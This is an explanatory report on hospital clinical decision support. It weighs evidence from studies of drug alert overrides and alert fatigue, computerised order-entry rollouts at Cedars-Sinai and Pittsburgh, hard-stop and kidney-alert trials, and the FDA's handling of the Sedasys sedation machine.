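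Of the 50 events that reviewers rated serious, 36 were a prolonged QT interval, an abnormality on a heart tracing. The QT interval is the time the heart's main chambers take to contract and reset. A long interval can lead to a fatal rhythm, but the patient may feel nothing. The team counted any corrected interval above 500 milliseconds as an injury. It also considered the patient's interval before treatment when it judged the override. A patient who started near 500 was probably more likely to have the override classed as inappropriate, and also more likely to pass 500 whatever the doctor prescribed.

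In the only life-threatening event, a doctor overrode an alert about giving trazodone, a sedating antidepressant, to a patient taking the HIV drug ritonavir. The patient had arrived with a corrected QT interval of 535 milliseconds, already well above the limit, and was also receiving quetiapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. The patient's heart stopped, and the patient died a few days later. Although the override looks like a bad decision, the reviewers could only call trazodone a possible cause.

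Harm also followed some appropriate overrides. If both rates refer to the 1,636 cases in which the patient received the drug, about 43 of the 56 events followed overrides that the pharmacists had judged appropriate, and about 13 followed the others. The appropriate overrides were individually less risky, but there were far more of them. Following every alert that doctors wrongly dismissed would therefore have prevented at most about a quarter of the events.

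The study has other limits. It covers one hospital and selected kinds of alert, about 10% of those displayed in the five categories. It tracked injuries only until the patient went home, which is too early to catch the muscle damage simvastatin can cause. It also compares good overrides with bad ones, so it can't show whether patients do better with the alerts than without them. According to AHRQ PSNet's summary of the inpatient study, drug alerts had yet to improve clinical outcomes.

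### A 39-fold overdose

In July 2013 a children's hospital belonging to the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old boy about 39 tablets of the antibiotic Septra. UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015) confirms that he should have had one. Wachter, a physician at UCSF, reconstructed the case in the book *The Digital Doctor* and the series *The Overdose* (2015).

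The boy, who took Septra to prevent repeated infections caused by a rare genetic disease, was in hospital for a routine colonoscopy. The Doctor Weighs In's *Wachter’s Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT* recounts that the error began when a pharmacist asked the resident, a doctor in training, to re-enter the Septra order as 160 mg. The resident had ordered the drug by body weight, and the calculated dose did not match the tablet, which contains 160 mg of one of the two active ingredients.

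The resident typed 160, meaning milligrams, but the order screen had defaulted to milligrams per kilogram. The software multiplied the dose by the boy's weight of about 38.5 kg, so the order came to 38½ tablets instead of one. It then correctly displayed overdose alerts to the resident and the pharmacist, but neither alert blocked the order. The resident dismissed the first, and the pharmacist dismissed the second and approved the order.

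A $7 million robot packed the tablets. UCSF had installed it in 2010 to reduce human error, but according to the blog Rough Type, a pharmacist or technician doing the packing would almost certainly have noticed something wrong.

The last person to check the dose was the nurse, who had worked at the hospital for ten months. According to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016), the dose seemed like a lot to her. She thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, but decided not to. She scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the screen confirmed the dose of 39 tablets. She wondered whether the boy was part of a research programme. She unwrapped the tablets, which filled half a cup, and he swallowed them all. Hours later he had a major seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

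The staff made both of the errors that decision support encourages. The resident and the pharmacist rejected a correct warning, and the nurse accepted false reassurance from a barcode scan. The scan only checks that the tablet matches the order, so it can't catch a mistake in the order itself, but a nurse could easily take it as a second opinion on the dose.

Wachter plausibly blames the dismissed alerts on how many alerts doctors and pharmacists see, but the sequence of events suggests that something else may also have contributed. The resident had just corrected the order at the pharmacist's request, and the pharmacist saw the requested number, 160, in the new order. Each had a reason to think the dose was settled, and might have dismissed the alert even if it had been the only one that day.

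### Is it alert fatigue?

Researchers often attribute dismissed alerts to fatigue, but they seldom define fatigue precisely enough to test that explanation. Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that set out how to measure alert fatigue. That review used the number of alerts as a proxy, which assumes, rather than tests, that more alerts make doctors pay less attention.

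Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue by a sustained fall in appropriate responses. A hospital using this measure would have to review a sample of alerts every month, including those that doctors accepted, and work out how often the response was right. Suppose doctors responded correctly to 85% of alerts in the first three months and to 65% in every month of the following year, with no change in staffing or patients. That would be good evidence of fatigue, whereas a single bad month might only mean that the ward was busy.

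Most hospitals would struggle to do this because chart review is slow, and a hospital whose alerts have been running for a decade has no fresh baseline. Long-term data on overrides alone can't show whether the overrides were correct. Topaz and colleagues found that the override rate for opioid allergy alerts rose over ten years, to 89.7% in 2013. Doctors may have grown tired of the alerts, or more side effects may have been recorded as allergies, in which case more of the overrides were correct.

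The overrides at the Alabama hospital hint more strongly at fatigue. Doctors there overrode 98.9% of allergy alerts, and the rate hardly varied with the content: 98.5% when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, 98.9% when it was not, and 98.7% when the order matched the recorded allergen exactly. If doctors had been weighing each alert, these rates would probably have differed more. Some told the researchers informally that they expected these alerts and picked a meaningless reason to get past them. Nobody reviewed the charts, so the number of mistaken overrides is unknown.

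Interviews suggest that "alert fatigue" covers different experiences. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), spoke to 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some no longer noticed certain alerts. Others recognised them from a title or colour and clicked without reading, which one doctor compared to "whack-a-mole". Still others found it an effort to work out what an alert meant.

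These differences matter when inferring fatigue from how fast doctors click. Many interviewees thought they could recognise familiar alerts quickly and correctly, and did not feel tired by them. Some alerts they dismissed at once were still useful as brief reminders. But doctors who had started reading alerts again because of a mistake said they tended to slip back into clicking through. The effect of training or warnings about carelessness may therefore wear off if the alerts stay the same.

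### Removing alerts that nobody needs

Brigham and Women's Hospital lost the benefit of years of refining its alerts when it replaced its own software with a commercial system in May 2015. The number of alerts rose about fivefold, and doctors overrode some types significantly more often. Part of the change may be due to timing, because the new system displayed alerts when doctors signed an order, while the old one displayed them when doctors began it. But the hospital had also lost its tailored rules, including those that kept electrolytes out of the kidney alerts.

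Reviewers often agree with doctors who dismiss allergy alerts. At one Alabama hospital, 70% of the allergy alerts in 2023 were for a drug the patient had already received. In 52% of all the allergy alerts, the patient had received the drug after the allergy was recorded. The researchers conclude that the hospital could suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts.

The lower figure is safer. If a patient received the drug before the allergy was entered, a reaction to that dose may be the reason for the entry. A later dose doesn't prove tolerance either, because the study checked only whether staff had given the drug, not how the patient fared. A cautious rule would suppress the alert only if the patient had received the drug after the allergy entry with no recorded reaction.

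Switching off allergy alerts altogether would be riskier. In the Boston intensive care units, reviewers judged 89.1% of overrides appropriate when the drug exactly matched the recorded allergen, but only 69.0% when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. The second group had only 29 overrides, about nine of them inappropriate. Wong and colleagues recommend that software distinguish a true allergy such as anaphylaxis, a severe and sometimes fatal reaction, from an intolerance such as nausea. They also note that, of 99 overrides for acetaminophen (paracetamol), only 10 involved a recorded allergy to acetaminophen alone. The others involved products that combine it with another drug, such as the opioid oxycodone, and that other drug may have caused the reaction.

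Wong and colleagues also suggest that the software act on the reason a doctor gives for overriding an alert. If a doctor dismisses a warning about an interaction between digoxin and amiodarone, two heart drugs, by choosing "will monitor", the software could order the blood test for digoxin. That would turn a vague promise into monitoring. It would help with interaction alerts because simply reducing their number could remove warnings that doctors are wrong to ignore.

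Other needless alerts come from faulty rules or from a poor fit with the way staff work. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, looked for such alerts at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. They ranked about 1,500 pop-up alerts by how often staff overrode them in the first half of 2023, and found that 11 accounted for nearly half of all overrides. They left out drug interaction and allergy alerts, so their numbers don't apply directly to those, but their method could.

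A panel of more than 30 specialists considered why each of the worst alerts existed and why staff ignored it. The top one reminded doctors to verify a new patient's home medications. Staff took no action 299,523 of the 303,166 times it appeared. The panel found that the alert fired when a physician opened the medication list before the pharmacist had finished checking it, so the physician could often do nothing useful in response.

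Sudden changes in the number of overrides were as informative as high totals. Overrides of an alert about isolating infectious patients rose sharply in April 2023, but technicians found no fault in the rule. The likely cause was that the Mayo Clinic had ended universal masking around that time, so the alert no longer matched what staff were doing. Regular monitoring could catch such problems early.

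Some bad alerts are harder to remove. The panel classed four of the eight alerts with persistently high overrides as regulatory, such as reminders to complete the paperwork for a blood transfusion. A hospital may keep such an alert to satisfy an inspector even if its staff ignore it almost every time. Al Wahsh and colleagues offer a way to find faulty alerts, but they did not test whether fixing them makes patients safer.

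### What hospital doctors want from alerts

Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 15 clinicians at Brigham and Women's and seven people who design, approve or maintain its alerts. The clinicians were less hostile to the alerts than one might expect from their override rates. They described alerts about drug interactions and allergies as good to know, even though these alerts often did not change what they did. They objected most to alerts that were technically correct but did not account for something in the record that made the alerts irrelevant to the patient.

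They also accepted that serious dangers justify some false alarms. "For things that are more serious, having false positives is tolerable," one said. They wanted pop-ups for urgent dangers, and quiet flags or a batch to deal with later for the rest. This is close to the threshold reasoning set out earlier.

Several of their suggestions are modest. Doctors should not have to explain an override again if they have already done so in a note to the pharmacist. If an alert recommends an order, it should include that order so the doctor doesn't have to look for it. One clinician asked why doctors had to approve antiseptic wipes for a patient with a central line (a tube into a large vein) when a nurse could order them.

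The people who run the alerts worried more about missing a danger than about interrupting a doctor. One said the balance tilted towards the view that "over alerting is better than under alerting". Some described colleagues who did not trust clinicians to do the right thing without a pop-up. An information systems employee thought an alert that clinicians accepted 20% of the time was "a really good" one, though it would interrupt them without changing what they do the other 80% of the time.

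That difference helps explain why alerts accumulate. The hospital had become reluctant to add new alerts, but it seldom changed or retired old ones, and changes could take months because they had to go through several committees. Clinicians could complain in a comment box, but the hospital had no regular way of consulting them. The sample was small and probably skewed towards people with strong opinions. Only four of the about 444 clinicians first invited agreed to take part, and the researchers recruited the other 11 through colleagues who thought they might be interested.

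The hospital did have one useful safeguard for new alerts. Before switching one on, staff usually ran it for a few weeks without showing it to anyone and recorded when it would have fired. They could also use these records to check how often the alert would have been right, before any doctor learned to ignore it.

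## When clinicians could not easily refuse

A doctor can click past most drug alerts in a second or two, but some software is much harder to refuse. The clearest case is computerised physician order entry, in which doctors type their orders for drugs, tests and diets into a computer instead of writing them on paper. Doctors can still dismiss the alerts it shows them. But once a hospital stops accepting paper, nobody acts on an order that isn't in the computer, so doctors can refuse the system itself only by getting the hospital to switch it off.

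### Three months at Cedars-Sinai

In January 2003, doctors at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center, a large private hospital in Los Angeles, got the hospital to suspend Patient Care Expert, an order-entry system it had designed itself and launched the previous October. Digital Health's *Cedars-Sinai Suspends Use of New Clinical IT System* (2003) reports their complaints that the system endangered patients and created too much work. A man with heart failure reportedly went without his pills until he mentioned it to a nurse, and a baby reportedly received a local anaesthetic for a circumcision a day early. Administrators conceded that the system was slow and hard to use but denied that it was unsafe. According to an Associated Press story reposted in DocNotes' *Cedars-Sinai Medical Center suspends CPOE* (2003), more than 400 doctors confronted them at a staff meeting and voted almost unanimously to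 halt the system until the hospital had fixed it.

Ceci Connolly of the Washington Post reported on the hospital two years later in *Cedars-Sinai doctors cling to pen and paper*. One lung specialist said that a three-minute bedside task had taken 30 to 40 minutes on the computer. Another doctor had timed colleagues with a stopwatch to prove that such claims were exaggerated. The chief medical officer thought that "it almost doesn't matter what the actual time was". That may be true when trying to win doctors over, but the actual time does matter in deciding whether they were right.

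The alerts caused as much trouble as the typing. Stephen Uman, an infectious disease specialist, wanted to give a patient 1 gram of the antibiotic vancomycin, which pharmacies supply in multiples of 250 milligrams. The software rejected the order because it was 8% above the recommended dose of 928 milligrams. The software also caught a veteran doctor's error. The doctor had been prescribing ten times the proper dose of one drug for 20 years while nurses quietly corrected the prescriptions, and assumed the computer was at fault.

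Michael Shabot, who directed the hospital's information services, pointed out that doctors had cancelled 35% of the orders that triggered alerts. Some of those orders were presumably mistakes. Others may have been sound orders that doctors then entered another way, as physicians in the Seoul emergency department often did.

The vote also took the system away from people who liked it. Nurses were glad to stop guessing at doctors' handwriting, and an obstetrician had built a form for routine deliveries in which nearly every order took one click. The 400 doctors at the meeting were about a fifth of the roughly 2,000 who could admit patients to the hospital.

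The doctors were probably right that this version was not ready, though only a handful of anecdotes suggest that it hurt patients. Going back to paper also carried a risk. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, a meta-analysis that left out studies of children, associates order entry with about half as many preventable drug injuries as paper (risk ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.71). This may overstate the benefit, because only 6 of the 16 studies counted injuries, 13 were simple before-and-after comparisons, and a hospital that gave up after three months is unlikely to be among them. Cedars-Sinai put order entry off until at least 2006, according to California Healthline's *Cedars-Sinai Will Not Restart Computer Physician Order Entry System Before 2006*.

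### Pittsburgh keeps its system

Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh launched a commercial order-entry system in the same month as Cedars-Sinai and kept it. The rollout took six days. In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) studied 1,942 children transferred there from other hospitals, many of whom needed immediate treatment. In the 13 months before the launch, 39 of 1,394 died (2.80%). In the five months after it, 36 of 548 died (6.57%). At the earlier rate, about 15 of those 548 would have died. After the researchers adjusted for other factors linked to mortality, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high under the new system (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

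The researchers had expected mortality to fall, and they explain the rise mainly by delay. The table draws on The Hospitalist's *CODE PINK* (2006) and on an interview with Joseph Carcillo, one of the researchers, in *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006).

| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing for a child on the way | Doctors wrote orders in advance | Doctors waited until the child was on the system |
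| Entering an order | Seconds | 10 to 20 clicks for a child in intensive care |
| Getting an urgent drug | A nurse made it up from a cabinet near the bed | A nurse activated the order and the pharmacy processed it |
| Adding a drug as the child got worse | Straight away | Not while a pharmacist had the order open |

The computers also froze sometimes, and the extra work drew doctors and nurses away from the bedside, where they might have noticed a child getting worse. Carcillo wanted another way to order drugs in an emergency, but expected the hospital to reply that if it offered one, it shouldn't have the system at all.

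An earlier study at the same hospital found that injuries from drugs fell significantly after the launch. Both findings could be true, because checking every order prevents some wrong doses but also delays every correct one, and a child who needs several drugs within minutes is more likely to be harmed by the delay. Carcillo thought the system probably worked well for patients who didn't need drugs that urgently.

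A before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's effect from the effects of anything else that changed that autumn, and Han and colleagues said theirs could not establish cause and effect. The five months after the launch ran from October to March, so winter illness could have raised the death rate, but a comparison with the same five months of the previous year still showed an increase. *Implementation of computerized physician order entry for critical patients* objects to the unequal lengths of the two periods. Five months is also short enough that staff may have been learning the system for most of that time.

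Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006), in *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*, blamed changes the hospital made at the same time as it installed the software. Administrators could have reversed the decision to move urgent drugs to the central pharmacy, for instance, and still kept the software. This is a good defence of order entry in general but a weaker one of what happened in Pittsburgh, because doctors treating a child in an emergency there couldn't refuse the new procedures any more than the software. Sittig, Ash and colleagues (2006), whose co-authors included Shabot from Cedars-Sinai, praised the Pittsburgh team's courage in publishing and argued that order entry tends to fail because it disrupts routines that staff have refined over years.

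Other hospitals then installed similar systems without the rise in deaths. Seattle Children's Hospital, which used the same vendor, found no increase in deaths in its intensive care unit (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg, 2006, *Computerized provider order entry implementation*). Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford, which also used that vendor, began using its system in 2007, and its mortality was 20% lower over the following 18 months. In its own announcement, *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (2010), the hospital acknowledged that other projects may have contributed.

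Christopher Longhurst, who led the Stanford project, discussed the contrast in Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013). Stanford had customised the software heavily, learned from the earlier hospitals and tracked how long urgent orders took. Urgent drugs, scans and laboratory results came faster after the launch. Harm from medication, already rare, did not change significantly, so Longhurst suspects that speed explains much of the fall in deaths. If he is right, Stanford's result supports the explanation that deaths rose in Pittsburgh because the same kind of software slowed treatment there. But both studies are before-and-after comparisons, so any doubt this design raises about the Pittsburgh result also applies to Stanford's.

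Longhurst also says that Pittsburgh's extra deaths all came in the first three months. Healthcare Innovation's introduction to the interview says that staff in Pittsburgh looked for the causes and reversed the effect. Cedars-Sinai's doctors had their system for about the same length of time, so they may have rejected it at its worst, before it had a chance to improve. That wouldn't make the vote a mistake, because patients in those first months bear the risk even if the system improves later.

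### A near-hard stop in Philadelphia

Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a much narrower restriction. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (Septra, the drug in the UCSF overdose) can strengthen its effect enough to cause serious bleeding. At two academic medical centres in Philadelphia, the researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to an intervention group or a control group. If a clinician in the intervention group ordered one of the drugs for a patient on the other, a "nearly hard stop" alert appeared that was much harder to get past than an ordinary pop-up. Clinicians in the control group got the usual phone call from a pharmacist, according to the blog post *The CPOE patient safety dogma is gradually coming apart at the seams* (2010).

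The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 111 of 194 alerts in the intervention group (57.2%) and 20 of 148 in the control group (13.5%). Few changes to an alert affect doctors' behavior this much. The ten-minute limit may exaggerate the effect, though, because a pharmacist could easily have called later than that. The measure also doesn't show whether the clinician was right to give up the drug.

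The trial began in August 2006 and ended early, in February 2007, after the researchers found that the alert had delayed treatment for four patients in the intervention group. Two needed the antibiotic and two needed warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, says that the university's review board stopped the trial and that none of the four patients was harmed.

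The near-hard stop may well have done more good than harm. If clinicians in the intervention group had responded like the control group, about 26 of their 194 alerts would have led to the desired response. The near-hard stop therefore changed about 85 more orders, or roughly 21 for each delay. Its benefits outweighed its harms if the average benefit of avoiding the combination was more than a twenty-first of the average harm of a delay. That is plausible because a major bleed can kill, but the trial didn't show how many bleeds the alert prevented, and a patient who goes three days without an urgently needed antibiotic can die as well. The board had good reason to stop an experiment that kept treatment from people who needed it, but its decision doesn't show that a better-designed block would fail.

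Clinicians reordered within ten minutes after at least 83 of the 194 alerts, so it was possible to get past the alert. The clinicians treating those four patients either didn't find out how or accepted the warning that the combination was too dangerous.

### Kidney alerts that anyone could dismiss

An alert that is easy to dismiss can still do harm. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested a pop-up about a sudden loss of kidney function, which is common in hospital and easy to miss. Their trial randomly assigned 6,030 adults in six Yale New Haven Health System hospitals to have the alert or not. The alert appeared whenever someone who could write orders opened the chart of a patient assigned to it. Clicking "agree" or "disagree" silenced it for 48 hours, but only for that clinician, and a typical patient had seven clinicians.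 The alert linked to a set of low-risk tests and gave no advice about the patient's particular drugs.

The alert changed care slightly. Within a day, 38.4% of patients with the alert had an order for intravenous fluids, against 34.8% of those without it. Staff were also more likely to record the kidney injury, but patients did no better. Within 14 days, 21.3% of those with the alert and 20.9% of those without it had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe kidney injury.

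The averages concealed a large difference between hospitals.

| | Deaths with alert | Deaths without alert | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |

Wilson and colleagues planned to compare the hospitals, and they added a formal test for differences before the alert went live at the sites where harm later appeared. That test gave only a borderline result (P = 0.05). They decided to group the hospitals by teaching status after seeing the results. The P value for that split was much lower (0.001 for deaths), but it overstates the evidence, because researchers who divide patients into enough groups will eventually find one in which a harmless treatment appears to increase deaths.

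Other checks make chance a less plausible explanation. The death rate without the alert, 8.6%, was the same as the rate in those two hospitals two years earlier, so the comparison group's rate was not unusually low. Adjusting for differences between the patients reduced the relative risk of death with the alert to 1.58 but did not eliminate the increase.

However, the researchers could not find how the alert would have caused deaths. Drugs, specialist consultations, extra fluids and the number of other alerts did not explain them. The researchers speculate that the pop-up may have distracted staff from more important work, or pushed them to act when nothing needed doing.

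The teaching hospitals' results are a further reason for caution. If patients with the alert had died at the same rate as patients without it, the non-teaching hospitals would have had about 27 fewer deaths and the teaching hospitals about 28 more. If the first figure proved that the alert killed people, the second would prove by the same reasoning that it saved them. The difference in teaching hospitals was not statistically significant, but it would be a strange coincidence if real effects in opposite directions almost exactly cancelled out. Chance variation between hospitals around an effect close to zero would produce the same pattern.

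The most reasonable conclusion is that the alert was useless on average and might have been dangerous in some hospitals. Wilson and colleagues call the finding hypothesis-generating and say it is premature to blame the lack of teaching. They are less careful when they write that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect". That assumption had allowed them to run the trial without asking patients for consent.

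Later research has not confirmed the deaths. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in mortality. Alerts were associated with less worsening of kidney injury and more dialysis. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* notes that seven of ten earlier non-randomised studies reported better outcomes for patients, while the three randomised trials had less favourable results. The before-and-after studies of order entry were not randomised either, so their results may also be unreliable.

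Wilson's team later tested an alert that named the drugs that might be damaging a patient's kidneys, in a trial of more than 5,000 patients. MDedge's *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* reports that doctors stopped more of the drugs and that, according to Wilson, this did not endanger patients. One subgroup had better outcomes, but that result deserves the same suspicion as the finding on deaths in the earlier trial.

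### When blocking is justified

Reviews offer hospitals limited guidance on hard stops. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* covers 69 studies, almost all of which found better prescribing. Most of those that looked at patient outcomes reported a benefit, though the review cites the Philadelphia trial as an exception because of its delays. However, most of the alerts only interrupted the doctor, which is a much weaker measure than blocking the order.

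The threshold reasoning used earlier for single alerts can fill some of the gap. Turning a soft stop into a hard stop makes no difference when doctors would have followed the alert anyway. It matters only for the alerts they would have overridden. Let *a* be the share of those overrides that are appropriate, *B* the benefit of preventing an inappropriate one, and *D* the harm of delaying or preventing an appropriate one. Blocking does more good than harm when

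(1 − *a*)*B* > *aD*, or *B*/*D* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

Among Boston outpatients, reviewers found 92% of allergy overrides appropriate, so a hard stop would make sense only if *B* were more than 11.5 times *D*. For kidney alerts, they found 12% appropriate, so *B* would only need to be more than about a seventh of *D*. Interaction alerts are harder to judge because one group of reviewers found 12% of those overrides appropriate and another found 68.2%, which moves the threshold from about a seventh of *D* to just over twice *D*. A hospital should define an appropriate override before it decides to block any.

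The best candidates for a hard stop are orders that almost no patient could need, such as the 39-fold overdose at UCSF. Blocking any dose above, say, ten times the usual maximum would have stopped it, and a doctor could phone about the rare exception. The same software should let a doctor round 928 milligrams up to a gram. The size of the error matters more than the type of alert, so a hospital could keep a soft stop for slightly high doses and block only the extreme ones.

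Blocking is hardest to justify when the rule may be wrong. The review of 69 studies mentions an alert meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. Surgical infections rose afterward, though the alert may not have caused the increase. If such an alert were a hard stop, a surgeon who suspected it was causing infections could not override it to protect the next patient.

A hard stop is safer when doctors have a way past it, because that reduces *D*. The way past is usually a conversation. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* describes hard stops that a doctor can pass after consulting a pharmacist or a specialist. This adds a second opinion, but someone with the authority to release the order has to be available at any hour, or a two-minute delay could become a three-day one. Where doctors can foresee a legitimate need for the blocked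 combination, the software could ask about that need and let the order through without a call.

Some hospitals use a lighter barrier. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) is about Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, where doctors need a password to override an interaction alert. The password should prevent a careless click, but it wouldn't help a doctor who is confidently wrong, because typing it gives the doctor no new information about the patient.

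Hospitals need a way to get drugs to emergency patients without using the computer. In Pittsburgh, that would have meant keeping urgent drugs near the bed and accepting spoken orders, which staff would enter afterwards. Doctors might abuse this option to avoid ordinary paperwork, but a hospital can check for that by tracking how often they use it and for which patients.

Someone also has to look for harm from the block itself. The Philadelphia researchers found the four delays because they were monitoring for them. In the kidney trial, an outside safety board reviewed the results as they came in, but its analyses combined all six hospitals, so a rise in deaths at the two smallest sites could go unnoticed. A hospital group that installs a hard stop should count delayed treatments and deaths separately at each site and let staff there switch it off without waiting for the other sites.

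## Sedasys, the sedation machine that anaesthesiologists opposed

Sedasys, a machine made by a division of Johnson & Johnson, gave patients the sedative propofol and automatically reduced the dose if they seemed to be in trouble. The company designed it for colonoscopy, which examines the large bowel with a camera, and upper endoscopy, in which the camera goes down the throat. Propofol takes effect and wears off quickly, but slightly too much can stop a patient's breathing, so in the United States anaesthesiologists and nurse anaesthetists usually give it. Sedasys let a gastroenterologist and a nurse give it instead. Anaesthesiologists lobbied against the machine for years, and the company stopped selling it in 2016, less than two years after launch.

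Unlike the doctors at Cedars-Sinai, who voted down a system they had to use themselves, most anaesthesiologists would never have used Sedasys, but it could have taken over some of their paid work. That financial interest is a reason to check their warnings against evidence from people with less money at stake.

### How the machine worked

A clinician entered a dose rate. The machine calculated a larger first dose from the patient's weight, delivered it over three minutes and then continued at the chosen rate, according to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013). It monitored blood oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure throughout the procedure.

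It also checked whether the patient was still responsive by using a recorded voice and a vibrating handset to prompt them to press a button. According to NEJM Clinician, the machine treated a missing response as a sign of deep sedation and interrupted the drug. The patient's responsiveness also limited how far staff could raise the dose.

| What the machine detected | What it did |
|---|---|
| Blood oxygen below 96% | Raised the flow of oxygen from 2 to 8 litres a minute |
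| Blood oxygen down to 92% | Paused the propofol, then resumed at a lower rate after recovery |
| Blood oxygen at 88% or less | Raised the flow of oxygen to 12 litres a minute |
| Dangerously low oxygen, or no breathing | Stopped the propofol until a clinician restarted it |
| Abnormal blood pressure or heart rate | Sounded an alarm but left the dose alone |

The designers sensibly left the decision in the last row to the physician, because blood pressure can fall for reasons unrelated to the drug.

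The machine could lower the dose on its own but never raise it. Staff could raise it only once every three minutes, and the starting rate had a fixed maximum. They could also give a small extra dose by pressing a button, which then locked for 90 seconds. Staff could not override that lock, but if a patient had stopped breathing, the machine only warned against an extra dose and did not block it. Staff gave at least one extra dose in 77% of the colonoscopies in the machine's main trial, so safety still depended heavily on their judgement.

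The FDA approved the machine only for adults who were healthy or had mild disease. It could not be used on pregnant women, people with a full stomach or people allergic to eggs or soy.

### A trial of 1,000 patients

In *Computer-assisted personalized sedation for upper endoscopy and colonoscopy*, Pambianco, Vargo and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 496 patients to Sedasys and 504 to the usual sedation at eight American centres. The usual sedation combined a benzodiazepine, such as midazolam, with an opioid. In both groups, a nurse without training in general anaesthesia gave the drugs under a gastroenterologist's direction. The staff knew which method they were using, and one of the five authors worked for the manufacturer.

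The main outcome combined how often, for how long and how far a patient's blood oxygen fell below 90%. Among colonoscopy patients, the average score was 17.8 with Sedasys and 98.8 without it (P = 0.004). The difference in upper endoscopy was smaller and not statistically significant. Two centres had much more low oxygen than the others, but the colonoscopy result held when the FDA excluded them.

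| | Colonoscopy, Sedasys | Colonoscopy, usual sedation | Upper endoscopy, Sedasys | Upper endoscopy, usual sedation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen below 90% for over 15 seconds | 5% | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| No breathing for over 30 seconds | 35% | 33% | 38% | 40% |
| Average recovery time | 2.7 min | 6.3 min | 3.5 min | 7.0 min |
| Physician satisfaction, out of 100 | 92 | 76 | 92 | 77 |

Patients on Sedasys had less oxygen desaturation during colonoscopy than the comparison group, but stopped breathing about as often. This difference is probably partly because Sedasys automatically gave patients more oxygen when their levels dropped. The comparison group received at least 2 litres a minute, but without the automatic increase. Preventing low oxygen this way is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the machine sedated people more gently.

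Nobody died in either group, but the trial was too small to show much about rare deaths. When none of 496 patients dies, the true risk could still be as high as about 1 in 165 (the upper 95% confidence limit). If Sedasys killed one patient in 10,000, it would cause 100 deaths a year if a million people a year had it, but a trial of this size would have about a 95% chance of recording no deaths from it.

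### Refusal, approval and withdrawal

An FDA advisory panel voted 8–2 in May 2009 to approve the machine with conditions. But the agency told the company in February 2010 that it could not approve Sedasys, and formally denied approval that October. The FDA's *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* (2011), a notice of a hearing on the company's appeal, describes the disagreement.

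One dispute was over patients who became more deeply sedated than intended, 12 with Sedasys and 5 with the usual drugs. Five of the Sedasys patients and one of the others reached general anaesthesia. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the agency considered them a serious warning. It would not let people without training in general anaesthesia use the machine on the basis of an untested course. The company replied that the five episodes were brief and that none of those patients stopped breathing or ran low on oxygen. It also argued that the trial had validated the training because the trial investigators had received it.

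The other dispute was about the comparison group. The company had compared Sedasys with the sedation it expected the machine to replace, but the agency wanted a comparison with propofol given by anaesthesia professionals. According to *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative* in Becker's ASC Review, the company complained that the agency had never suggested this before rejecting Sedasys.

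The trial compared Sedasys with midazolam given by a nurse, which was the right comparison for patients who would otherwise have received that. It did not compare the machine with sedation by an anaesthesiologist, which was the relevant alternative for other patients. The biggest savings would have come from replacing anaesthesiologists, so the company was promoting the machine partly for a use that its trial had not tested.

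The company withdrew its appeal in November 2011, about two weeks before the hearing, as the FDA announced when it cancelled the meeting. The agency approved Sedasys in May 2013 on these conditions:

- An anaesthesia professional had to be on site and immediately available.
- One trained member of the team had to manage the sedation and do nothing else during the procedure.
- The company had to study whether staff responded to alarms in 866 patients. A single confirmed failure to respond would keep the on-site rule in place.
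- It also had to count how often anaesthesia professionals had to step in and rescue a patient, among 7,430 patients.

The larger study would have included about 15 times as many Sedasys patients as the trial. The FDA wanted 99% confidence that such rescues occurred in no more than one patient in 1,000. The on-site rule would have stayed in place after two rescues, or after one caused by poor training. The study could have settled much of the argument about safety, but the FDA lists both studies as terminated.

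Sedasys went on sale in October 2014. By May 2015 only four American hospitals were using it, according to the Americus Times-Recorder's *Sedation device could replace doctors* (2015). The manufacturer began a recall that month, after finding that disinfectants not listed in its instructions were damaging the plastic of the control unit. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' database entry *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* shows that the FDA put the recall in its most serious class.

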